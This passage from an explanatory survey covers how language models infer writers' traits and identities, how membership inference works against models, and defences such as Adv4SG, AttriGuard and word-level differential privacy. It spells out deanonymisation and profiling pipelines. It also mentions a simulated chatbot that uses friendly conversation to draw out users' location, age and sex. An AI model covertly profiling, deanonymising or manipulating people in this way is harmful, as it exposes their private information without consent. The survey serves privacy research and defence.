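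Staab and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from PAN 2018, a competition in which programs guessed a Twitter user's gender from 100 tweets. The best competitor trained a specialised model on 3,000 labelled users and was right 82.2% of the time, while GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time with no such training. The comparison is approximate because Staab and colleagues did not have access to the competition's test set and instead tested GPT-4 on 1,900 users from the training set.

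Language models use correlations too. In another test, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about a person, such as job, income and area of residence, and asked it to guess another. It guessed place of birth, income and sex almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 census records.

Guesses based on correlations can be wrong about unusual people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a case, chosen to run against stereotype, in which leading models misjudged a writer's age and their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. To prevent such mistakes, one prompt in *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the texts contain no concrete clue.

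### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit profiles

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. The researchers read every profile, recorded whatever they could work out about eight traits, and rated how certain they were. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for up to three guesses per trait. These are GPT-4's results on the labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about:

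| Trait | Profiles with a label | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Overall, GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. Unlike the model, the researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases.

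The test covered only the 1,066 labels that the researchers could assign with reasonable certainty, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight traits. The figures therefore do not mean that GPT-4 could learn eight facts about almost anyone. The labels were the researchers' judgments, not facts confirmed by the writers. Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, since its accuracy rose to 92.7% on a subset that two people had labelled independently and agreed on.

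Many of the clues were indirect. GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time after a commercial tool had masked dates, numbers and names, including place names.

The larger change is in speed and cost. Labelling the profiles took people 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Staab and colleagues therefore describe it as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. But GPT-4 processed eight profiles at once. If it had processed them one at a time, it would have been roughly 30 times faster than people.

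An attacker can also prompt people to reveal more. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. GPT-4 played both parts, so the result may not hold for real users.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are often better at this task, but size alone is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models usually inferred traits more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families. A Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters outperformed a Qwen3 model with 14 billion.

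Wrong guesses can still be useful to a profiler if they are close to the truth. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) reports that most errors about occupation and interests confused closely related categories. Labelling a programmer as an engineer, for example, may make little difference to an advertiser.

### From traits to names

A few traits can be enough to identify someone. Postcode, date of birth and sex together single out an estimated 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the person behind an anonymous account.

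The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment worked in the opposite direction and on a larger scale. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the attack looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users:

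1. A language model summarises each user's posts as a short biography.
2. The software turns the biographies into embeddings and finds the 100 closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. A cheap model picks the likeliest match or declines to choose.
4. A stronger model checks that match and gives a confidence score. The attacker ignores answers below a threshold.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the attack found 45.1% of the accounts. Embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an older method based on lists of attributes found 0.1%.

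Two features of the test make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. The targets had openly linked their accounts, so they had probably made little effort to hide. Everyone in the test also had an account to find. Suppose only one person in 100 did, and the attack still guessed wrong in about 0.5% of searches. In 10,000 searches, it would find about 45 of the 100 real accounts and name about as many wrong ones.

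People are easier to identify when they write more. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films mentioned, the apparent ratings and the dates. With the threshold set so that 90% of answers were right, they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

Similar attacks work on data that contains almost no prose. In 2006, Netflix released film ratings without customers' names, and researchers later matched some of the ratings to public reviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this matching with AI agents. In the test with the least information about each person, the agents identified 79.2% of them, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

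### Naming the author of a single text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web access, list of suspects or writing samples. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

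It also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, although the rate varied from 79% on a forum for C++ programmers to 13% on one about anthropology. For people with more than 500 posts in the past year, it was right on 69% of comments. On the texts from public sources, it was right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%, so an attacker could act on those answers and ignore the rest.

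Most people have published far less than a conference reviewer or a prolific Reddit user. Desai and colleagues gave another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, only a writer's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person. It later identified 92% of the stories by authors it had rated as very familiar, but less than 2% of texts by people it had rated as unknown. This is probably because the training data contained a lot of writing by the first group and little or none by the second.

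Even short requests to a chatbot can identify their author. Some people send their prompts through a service that hides their identity from the AI company, but the company still sees the words. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings of anonymous conversations with those of earlier conversations by known users. Users wrote a median of about 50 words per conversation.

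The attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of coding assistant users, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. At the same setting, it wrongly matched up to 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file. The coding test had only about 30 known users. Programmers were probably easier to identify because they return to the same projects.

### Comparing a text with near-copies

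None of these attacks needs to perturb the text. Some membership inference attacks do, because an attacker can learn something about a model's training data from how the model reacts to small edits.

In the simplest membership inference attack on a language model, the attacker suspects that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. But some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. Almost any model will have a low loss on "Thank you for your email", for example.

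Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, allow for this by comparing the text with near-copies of itself. The attacker makes $n$ copies, each with a word or so replaced, and suspects membership if

$$L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i) < \gamma$$

Here $L(x)$ is the model's loss on the original text, $\tilde{x}_i$ is one of the copies and $\gamma$ is a threshold below zero. The copies should be about as natural as the original, so if the model predicts the original much better than the copies, it was probably trained on that exact wording.

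Suppose the loss on a patient's letter is 2.1 and the average loss on its altered copies is 2.9. The gap is −0.8, below a threshold of −0.5, so the attacker concludes that the letter was in the training data. For "Thank you for your email", the figures might be 1.2 and 1.4. The gap is only −0.2, so the attacker does not conclude that this sentence was in the training data, even though its loss is lower than the letter's.

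The attack depends on good copies, because an awkward substitute would raise the loss on a copy whether or not the original was a training text, and the attack would then wrongly label some texts as training data. Mattern and colleagues made 100 copies of each text, each with one word replaced by a suggestion from BERT. BERT can suggest an opposite for a hidden word, so they left the original word in place and randomly blanked out most of its embedding, which preserves some of its meaning.

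They tested the attack on small GPT-2 models that they had trained on news items, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. They compared it with attacks that use a reference model, a second model trained on other text, to estimate how predictable a text is in general. The table shows the share of training texts that each attack found when it wrongly accused 1% of other texts:

| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
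|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Reference model trained on similar text | 4.9% | 6.6% | – |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Reference model trained on text from the same source | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Neighbourhood comparison is the best choice for an attacker who cannot get text from the same source, such as other letters from the same clinic. But it finds fewer than one in ten training texts, compared with 1% for random guessing, and on Wikipedia it is only slightly better than guessing.

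### How much editing a label withstands

If a service returns only labels and withholds its scores, an attacker cannot calculate a loss. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) instead perturbs an input and checks whether its label changes. Training tends to increase the margin on training examples, so changing their labels usually takes a larger perturbation. *MIST* (2023) states the resulting rule, which is to find a close version of the input with a different label and predict that the input was in the training data if the distance between them is large.

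With text, an attacker could count how many word swaps it takes to change the classifier's label. If a letter keeps its label through 12 swaps and similar letters lose theirs after four, the classifier may have been trained on that letter. A spammer making the same edits would want the label to change after as few swaps as possible, whereas this attacker only wants to know the number.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their attack worked as well as attacks that use confidence scores, so hiding the scores does not solve the problem. The only defences that made a meaningful difference were a strong penalty on large weights in the model and differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any single example can affect the result.

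The method is harder to use on text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that words do not vary continuously as pixels do, and that the size of language models makes it hard to find adversarial examples for measuring the distance. *OSLO* (2024) adds that label-only attacks usually need many queries and, unless the attacker accepts many false positives, find few training examples.

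A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker needs another measure of stability. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes one. The attacker gives the model the opening of a text and asks it to continue, then repeats the request with altered versions of the opening. The alterations include swapping 15% of the words with their neighbours, replacing words, and translating the opening into another language and back. Continuations that stay close to the real text despite these changes suggest that the model was trained on it.

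### Robust models can leak more

If a label that withstands perturbation is a sign of membership, adversarial training might make the sign clearer. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested this on image classifiers. They showed the attacker equal numbers of training and new images, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two attacks, one using ordinary images and the other using perturbed ones:

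| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Clothing | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 57.4% | 75.7% |

This is probably because a hardened model is trained only on perturbed versions of its training images. On the animal and vehicle dataset, the hardened model correctly classified 96% of perturbed training images but only 47% of perturbed new ones. An attacker can perturb an image and check the model's confidence in the right label. If it stays high, the image was probably in the training set. Song and colleagues found higher leakage with all six hardening methods they tried, including three with proofs of robustness.

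Their experiments covered only images. The same could happen with text, since adversarial training makes a classifier's labels more stable around each training text. But the effect may be smaller for methods that also improve accuracy on new text, because a smaller gap between a model's performance on training texts and on new ones usually makes membership harder to infer. In the test on animals and vehicles, hardening raised the error rate on unaltered new images from 5% to about 13%, whereas the embedding shifts that Miyato and colleagues used lowered the error rate on new film reviews. A clinic that hardens a classifier trained on patients' letters would therefore need to measure the leakage before and after.

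### Doubts about membership tests on language models

The GPT-2 models in the neighbourhood experiment were small, and each had trained on at most 150,000 texts from one source. A large language model trains on vastly more text and may process most of it only once, so any one text affects it less. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that membership inference attacks on such models, including neighbourhood comparison, barely beat random guessing in most settings.

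They also traced some earlier successes to flawed benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark uses old Wikipedia articles as training texts and articles written after the model's release as unseen texts. A program could separate the two by looking for recent names and events, without querying the model. A high score may therefore show only that the attack can tell old text from new. Mattern and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing each collection into two groups and training on only one.

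Membership is hard to define for text. If the training data contains a patient's letter with one word changed, the original letter is not a member, although the model was trained on nearly everything in it. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) uses this ambiguity to attack membership tests. Someone who controls the training data can replace texts that resemble the target with others that also resemble it. This can make the test give the wrong answer without changing whether the target is a member.

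## Changing one's own words to mislead a profiling classifier

People who do not want a program to guess their age, gender or location from their posts can try to write differently. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt tested this in 2012 by asking people to disguise their writing style. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) reports that the disguise made programs that identify the author of a text much less accurate.

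Disguising one's writing style by hand is hard. A program called Anonymouth helps by comparing a draft with the writer's earlier texts and other people's, then suggesting words to add or remove. But Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, point out that it doesn't suggest what to replace the removed words with or where to put the added ones, so the writer still has to do most of the rewriting.

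### Swapping words that point to one gender

Reddy and Knight wrote a program that makes the changes automatically. In their example, most gender classifiers would attribute the tweet "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" to a woman because of "OMG", the stretched "so" and the exclamation marks. "Dude I'm so stoked" has the same message, but classifiers are more likely to label it "male".

The writer picks a target label, and the program measures how strongly each word points to it in a collection of posts by men and women. If $P(w, y)$ is the share of all the words in the collection that are the word $w$ written by someone with label $y$, the association between the word and the label is

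$$\text{nPMI}(w, y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(w, y)}$$

A word's score is its association with the target label minus its association with the other label. In an invented example, suppose men and women wrote equal amounts of the text. "Excited" makes up 0.2% of the words, and 60% of its uses are by women. "Stoked" makes up 0.1%, and 70% of its uses are by men. For a writer who wants the label "male", "excited" scores −0.06 and "stoked" scores 0.11, so replacing "excited" with "stoked" helps.

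The program replaces only words with negative scores. A replacement must have a higher score and an embedding close to that of the original word. The program then picks the qualifying word that best fits the original word and the two words on either side.

Reddy and Knight tested the program on tweets and Yelp reviews, inferring each writer's gender from their first name. They trained the profiler on some people's posts and used other people's posts to choose the edits, so the program had no access to the profiler, though they assumed the profiler counted words. The edits made the profiler significantly more likely to give the target label.

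Some of the program's edits changed the meaning, such as replacing "Lafayette" with "Plano" and "burgers" with "paninis". Reddy and Knight did not ask readers to judge the results. They also left out reviews of businesses reviewed mostly by one gender, because they thought it futile to disguise a review full of words such as "pedicure" or "barber" without distorting its message.

### Perturbing ratings instead of words

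AttriGuard, the 2018 defence for app ratings, adapted an evasion attack to mislead profiling classifiers. Its test covered people from 25 cities. Most of the classifiers that Jia and Gong trained guessed a person's city correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. After the defence changed three or four ratings per person, the accuracy of several classifiers fell below that 10%.

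The changes kept the attacker's accuracy below 15% even when the defender and the attacker had trained their classifiers on different people. Jia and Gong also tried an attack that smooths out unusual ratings before guessing the city. It withstood the defence better than most of the other attacks, but its accuracy was only 27% without the defence and still fell towards 10% with it.

### How Adv4SG edits a post

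Li, Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversary for Social Good*, applied the same idea to text with a program called Adv4SG. It works on one post at a time:

1. The defender trains a surrogate profiler on posts by people who make the trait public.
2. For each word, the program finds its saliency, which is how steeply the score of the writer's true label changes with the word's embedding. It multiplies this by the largest fall in the score that any permitted replacement would cause.
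3. It converts the results into probabilities, so that it usually edits the important words first.
4. It collects up to eight candidates for the chosen word and inserts the one that most raises the score of a wrong label.
5. If no version of the post misleads the surrogate, a genetic search combines the best versions and edits them further.

If $s_y$ is the score of the true label, $x$ is the post and $x_{i \to c}$ is the post with word $i$ replaced by candidate $c$, the importance of the word is

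$$r_i = \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial w_i} \times \max_c \left[ s_y(x) - s_y(x_{i \to c}) \right]$$

As in the PWWS attack, the second factor takes into account that some important words have no good replacement. The program chooses word $i$, which has importance $r_i$, with probability $e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, where the sum is over all the words. For example, if a post has three words with importance 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the program picks them 74%, 14% and 12% of the time.

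The candidate replacements include the word's neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which a language model filters by how well they fit the sentence. They also include misspellings, because Li and colleagues expect readers of social media to tolerate them. The program can add, delete, swap or replace letters, or use digits, as in "str8" for "straight". Most of these edits leave the first and last letters unchanged, and the program never alters a word it has already misspelled.

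The search follows the genetic attack of 2018, using 40 versions of the post and running for at most 10 rounds. It stops if it would have to change more than 25% of the words.

One example tweet mentions "the white queso dip from farm fresh". The surrogate placed the writer in the South of the United States with 77% confidence. After Adv4SG replaced "queso" with "cheese", the surrogate placed the writer in the Northeast with 62% confidence. In another tweet, replacing "awesome" with "amazing" and "check" with "chechk" changed the profiler's prediction from "male" with 53% confidence to "female" with 84% confidence.

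### What the edits achieved

Li and colleagues tested Adv4SG on tweets and blog posts. The profiler chose between four regions for location, between male and female for gender, and between teenagers and adults aged 23 to 45 for age. These are the results when Adv4SG could use the profiler itself as its surrogate:

| Trait | Average words per post | Average words changed | Profiler's accuracy before | Profiler's accuracy after |
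|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (tweets) | 31 | 1.8 | 47.76% | 2.19% |
| Gender (tweets) | 15 | 1.4 | 62.25% | 18.42% |
| Gender (blogs) | 51 | 2.9 | 69.20% | 9.66% |
| Age (blogs) | 61 | 5.2 | 72.92% | 13.65% |

A single edit misled the profiler about location for roughly 57% of the tweets, but about age for only 9% of the posts, partly because the posts were longer and contained more evidence.

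Adv4SG usually had a higher attack success rate than older attacks on the same posts:

| Trait | Adv4SG | Genetic attack (2018) | Particle swarm | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (tweets) | 97% | 86% | 95% | 83% | 56% |
| Gender (tweets) | 74% | 56% | 68% | 62% | 32% |
| Gender (blogs) | 89% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 54% |
| Age (blogs) | 82% | 72% | 74% | 59% | 18% |

Another table in the paper swaps the two blog figures for Adv4SG and the genetic attack, but the order here fits the accuracy figures. Li and colleagues limited the swarm attack to eight substitutes per word, and it might have done better with its usual supply.

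Much of Adv4SG's advantage over the older genetic attack came from misspellings. For gender on Twitter, adding them to the older attack raised its success rate from 56% to 72%, and choosing words by importance added only two more percentage points. A profiler that corrects spelling before classifying a post could undo part of the gain.

The profilers were also weak. The one for gender on Twitter was right only 12 percentage points more often than a coin toss, and many of its correct answers may have been close calls, like the 53% in the "check" example. Li and colleagues used a small recurrent network, an older type of model that reads text word by word, because an attacker could train one cheaply. They acknowledge that its limited ability may have helped Adv4SG. In the tests by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 guessed gender correctly for 90% of Twitter users, but it had 100 tweets from each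 person instead of one.

Li and colleagues also do not report any test of whether readers accepted the edits. The published examples suggest mixed results. Replacing "queso" with "cheese" is unobtrusive, but in a blog post Adv4SG changed "over the next two weeks" to "over the future two weeks".

### Telling the software one's age

Adv4SG edits a post only if the surrogate has predicted the trait correctly, so it requires the true trait as input. Writers know their own age and gender but may not want to enter them into a program. Jia and Gong warn that software that collects private traits creates a single point of failure, because anyone who breaks into it learns every user's traits. AttriGuard avoids this risk because it does not require the true trait.

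Li and colleagues suggest building Adv4SG into the page where people write their posts, and show a mock-up for Facebook. That would help against outside companies but not against the social network, which would receive both the original post and the trait the writer wants to hide. To keep both private, Adv4SG would have to run on the writer's own device.

### When the broker uses a different profiler

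A data broker will not share its profiler, so edits designed to mislead a substitute model have to mislead the broker's model too. Li and colleagues made edits against each of four kinds of neural network and tested them on the other three. The network being tested mislabelled between 31% and 77% of the edited posts, averaging 64% for gender on blogs and 41% for location.

These rates are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not report how many of the same posts the second network mislabelled before the edits. The location profiler in the main test was wrong about more than half of all unedited tweets, so an error rate of 41% may have little to do with the edits. The four networks were also trained on the same data, which probably made the edits transfer between them more easily than they would to a real broker's classifier.

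*Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) considers a writer who has neither the broker's model nor its data. The writer trains a substitute profiler on a weakly labelled corpus, one whose labels come from a rough, error-prone method, and uses a language model to help choose replacement words. The edits also worked well against the target profiler, reducing its accuracy to below chance.

### Why always being wrong is a bad disguise

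Below-chance accuracy is the wrong goal when a trait has two values, because a broker who knows about the defence can reverse every answer. If everyone used Adv4SG, reversing the answers would raise the accuracy for gender on blogs from 9.66% to 90.34%, compared with 69.20% before any editing. It would also give 81.58% for gender on Twitter and 86.35% for age, so the profiler would do better on the protected posts than on the original ones.

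This happens because Adv4SG flips most of the correct answers and leaves the wrong ones alone, so almost every answer is wrong.

With four regions, the broker learns less from a wrong answer. If the other three are equally likely, choosing one at random would be right about 33% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected by chance but worse than the profiler's original 48%.

Reversing every answer improves the broker's accuracy only if enough people use the defence. Given the figures for gender on blogs, the threshold is about 32% of writers using Adv4SG, where the broker's accuracy without reversal falls to 50%. Below that share, the broker does better to leave the answers as they are, and the few people who use the defence are well hidden. But a broker who can tell which writers use the defence can reverse the answers for those people alone, however few they are.

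A safer goal is to make the profiler's prediction independent of the trait, as AttriGuard does by choosing its target label at random. Adv4SG could choose one of the two labels by coin toss and edit the post only if the surrogate does not already predict that label. Adv4SG would then not need to know the writer's true trait, and if the edits always worked, the profiler would be right half the time.

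Chance level depends on the population. If 70% of the people on a forum are men, a broker who ignores the posts and always guesses "male" will be right 70% of the time, and no editing can prevent that. AttriGuard can set its target probabilities to match the population. In Jia and Gong's test, matching the population protected people better than giving every city the same probability.

Small departures from chance add up over many posts. Suppose a profiler classifies 55% of a writer's protected posts correctly and its mistakes are independent. A majority vote over 101 posts would then be correct about 84% of the time. If the profiler classified 45% of posts correctly, the broker could reverse the result of the vote and get the same accuracy.

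The coin toss also fails if the broker can spot the edits. The program edits a post only when it needs to change the label, so if there are only two labels, an edited post must originally have had the opposite label from the one it has now. A defender could hide the original label by also making harmless edits to posts that already have the chosen label.

### Hiding who wrote a text

Research on hiding an author's identity has given more attention to whether a broker can spot edits. In these studies, the attacker has writing samples from several people and uses a program to decide which of them wrote an anonymous text.

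Mutant-X, a program from 2019, hides a text's author with a genetic search much like Adv4SG's. Guided by an attribution program, it swaps words for others with similar meaning and sentiment until that program attributes the text to someone else. DS-PAN, a competing method, simplifies the text by fixed rules. It expands or contracts phrases such as "do not", removes some remarks in brackets and replaces words with synonyms.

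Zhai and colleagues tested both programs on posts by 15 bloggers. Their attribution program named the right blogger for 76.7% of the original posts, 50.7% of posts simplified by DS-PAN and 44.3% of posts rewritten by Mutant-X. Mutant-X had an advantage because the program guiding its changes was the same kind as the attribution program and was trained on the same posts. Even so, attribution remained far more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 6.7% of the time.

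Some writers may prefer to sound average rather than like somebody else. Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, describe a program that compares features of a text, such as sentence length and punctuation, with their averages across many texts. It then edits the text to bring it closer to those averages, for example by splitting long sentences. The aim is similar to keeping a profiler's accuracy at chance, because the edited text should not identify anyone in particular.

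### Spotting a disguised text

Mahmood and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that a program had disguised a text. They suspected that automatic edits would make the wording less smooth, so they used BERT and GPT-2 to estimate how likely each word was in its context. A classifier then used the pattern of likely and unlikely words to label the text as original or disguised.

They tested 160 versions of the detector on essays and blog posts edited by Mutant-X, DS-PAN and the averaging program. They scored each version by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are disguised with the share of disguised texts that the detector flags, and has a maximum of 1. The best versions averaged 0.87, with 0.92 and 0.95 on two sets of essays and 0.77 and 0.83 on two sets of blog posts.

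Those averages are somewhat inflated, because Mahmood and colleagues picked the best of 160 detectors for each set after seeing the results. Half of the detectors averaged more than 0.72. The detectors' average error rate was 7% for DS-PAN's texts, 48% for the averaging program's and 72% for Mutant-X's, so most detectors missed most of what Mutant-X had written.

The three programs produced 571 blog posts edited to disguise their authorship, but only 184 misled a separate attribution program. The best detectors spotted these 184 more easily than the full set, possibly because they contained more awkward wording.

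Detection works better against a few suspects than against the public. The best detector found 83% of the disguised blog posts that had evaded attribution and wrongly flagged about 2% of the originals. At those rates, most of a broker's flags would still be false alarms if disguised posts are rare, but an investigator checking ten anonymous letters would probably get none.

### Training on disguised texts

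An attacker who suspects a disguise can go further and train on disguised texts. Zhai and colleagues ran their training posts through Mutant-X and DS-PAN, then trained new attribution programs on the output. The table shows how often each one named the right blogger:

| Training posts | Test posts simplified by DS-PAN | Test posts rewritten by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 50.7% | 44.3% |
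| Output of both programs | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of the program that the writer used | 68.6% | 75.7% |

An attacker who knew that the writer had used Mutant-X was almost as accurate as one who had the original posts, at 75.7% compared with 76.7%. Training the attribution program on rewritten posts probably worked because Mutant-X leaves many of an author's habits in place and changes others consistently, so the program can learn each blogger's rewritten style.

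An attacker can benefit from training an attribution program on disguised text without knowing which disguising program a writer used, or whether the writer used one. When Zhai and colleagues trained the attribution program on the output of a different disguising program, or tested it on undisguised posts, its accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points. An attribution program trained without disguised text lost up to 32 points.

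This seems to contradict a result for Adv4SG. Li and colleagues retrained their profiler on edited posts and found that Adv4SG still succeeded almost as often. Its success rate fell from 82% to 76% for age on blogs and from 74% to 72% for gender on Twitter. It did not change for location, and it rose by about a point for gender on blogs.

The difference is that Li and colleagues let Adv4SG make new edits against the retrained profiler, whereas Zhai and colleagues did not let Mutant-X respond to the new attribution program. The Mutant-X test is closer to a real writer's position, because a broker can store a published post, obtain the program that disguised it and train a new profiler years later.

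An attacker may gain less from training on a rewriting program's output if the program varies its changes at random. Gröndahl and Asokan found this effect in *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019). When the program chooses between many paraphrases instead of always making the same changes, the attacker has no fixed pattern to learn.

### Invisible characters as a disguise

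Writers can also insert invisible characters without changing their words. Dilworth (2026), in *StegoStylo*, tried this on the sentence "Privacy for the weak and transparency for the powerful". He put an invisible character into one word, then two, and so on up to all nine.

A program that checks whether two texts have the same author gave the version with two altered words a score of 0.91, where anything above 0.5 counts as a match. The score fell to 0.22 with three altered words and to zero with seven or more. Dilworth concludes that altering a third of the words is enough to hide the author.

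One nine-word sentence is very little evidence for such a rule. The program also appears to have compared the altered versions with the original sentence rather than with other texts by the same author. The test shows that invisible characters can stop a program from matching words, but not how many a writer would need in a normal post.

In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) then tested the method on a whole essay, Eric Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*. An attribution program had to choose between Hughes and two other writers. Dilworth made 15 versions of the essay using machine translation, paraphrasing, imitation by a language model, and inserted characters (including homoglyphs and invisible characters), alone and in combination. He also changed American spellings to British ones.

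The program attributed all eight versions with inserted characters to the same wrong author, and all seven versions without them to Hughes. The comparison was unfair to the rewriting methods because the training texts included the original manifesto. A rewritten version therefore had to look different from a text in the training set, which is harder than disguising a new text.

Dilworth acknowledges that normalisation could remove the invisible characters and homoglyphs before the program processes the text, but he argues that websites often have to keep such characters to support other languages, and that some analysts prefer unaltered text. The characters may therefore protect a writer from a careless attacker, but a broker can clean its own copy of a post without changing what the website displays.

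In *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025), Dilworth warns that the characters could also mark a text as manipulated. The altered versions of the manifesto resembled each other and differed from ordinary text. Dilworth argues that this would not matter if everyone used the method, since all the users would look alike. Until then, it could single out the few people who do. The characters may also cause problems for blind people who use screen readers.

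### Random replacement with a guarantee

Metric differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a surrogate profiler. Software using this method replaces each word at random, usually favouring words with similar meanings, so that nobody can be sure which word the writer chose. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) cites a 2018 paper by Fernandes, Dras and McIver that uses a form of this method to hide authors' identities.

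Let $d(w, w')$ be the distance between two words, such as the distance between their embeddings. A random replacement method $M$ provides the guarantee if, for all words $w$ and $w'$ and every possible output $v$,

$$P(M(w) = v) \leq e^{\varepsilon\, d(w, w')}\, P(M(w') = v)$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. If "queso" and "cheese" are 0.5 apart and $\varepsilon$ is 1, no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely for one word as for the other. An attacker who thought the two words equally likely beforehand can therefore be at most 62% sure which one the writer used.

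One way to meet the condition is to choose the output $v$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon d(w, v)/2}$. The original word is always the likeliest single choice, but a large vocabulary contains thousands of unrelated words, and their small probabilities add up. Suppose "queso" has ten close neighbours at a distance of 0.5 and 20,000 unrelated words at a distance of 1.2 (invented numbers):

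| $\varepsilon$ | Limit on the ratio for "queso" and "cheese" | Word stays the same | Close neighbour | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 148 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 96.5% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 84.0% | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Strong protection replaces nearly every word with an unrelated one, turning the post into nonsense. With $\varepsilon$ at 20, a 31-word tweet would still contain about three unrelated words, and the guarantee would be so loose that it would hardly limit what an attacker could learn. Other distances would give different figures, and a smaller vocabulary can limit the damage, but stronger privacy still means losing more of the post's meaning.

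Adv4SG changed fewer than two words in an average tweet because it looked for the words that affected the profiler's prediction. Random replacement treats "queso" and "kitchen" alike, even if only one of them suggests where the writer lives. But its privacy guarantee does not depend on which profiler the broker uses, and it still holds if the broker knows exactly how the software works or retrains the profiler on the software's output.

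However, the guarantee covers only the choice of words, not the writer's traits. For two posts of the same length, the limit depends on the sum of the distances between their words. If a typical teenager's post and a typical adult's differ in most of their words, the limit is too loose to rule out telling them apart. The protection also weakens as people write more, because each new post gives the attacker more evidence. Replacing words one for one also doesn't hide the length of a post.

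Jia and Gong tested a related guarantee, local differential privacy, on app ratings. It makes any two people's data hard to tell apart, whether or not they are similar. To reduce the attacker's accuracy by the same amount, it had to change people's ratings far more than AttriGuard did. They explain that local differential privacy hides everything about a person's ratings, while AttriGuard has to hide only the city.

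## Protecting text from language models that reason about its writer

Suppose someone posts "The 28 tram was full again, so I walked up the hill and had a ginjinha before dinner." Replacing an ordinary word, such as "full" with "packed", would not hide the city from a language model, which can connect the 28 tram with Lisbon. Replacing "28 tram" with "bus" would still leave ginjinha, a cherry liqueur sold in small bars in Lisbon, as a clue. To hide the city, the writer has to remove both clues, for example by writing "The bus was full again, so I walked home and had a drink before dinner."

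Word swaps sometimes remove a clue about the writer by chance, as when Adv4SG changed "queso" to "cheese", but others, such as "amazing" for "awesome", leave the clues in place.

### Rewording and masking

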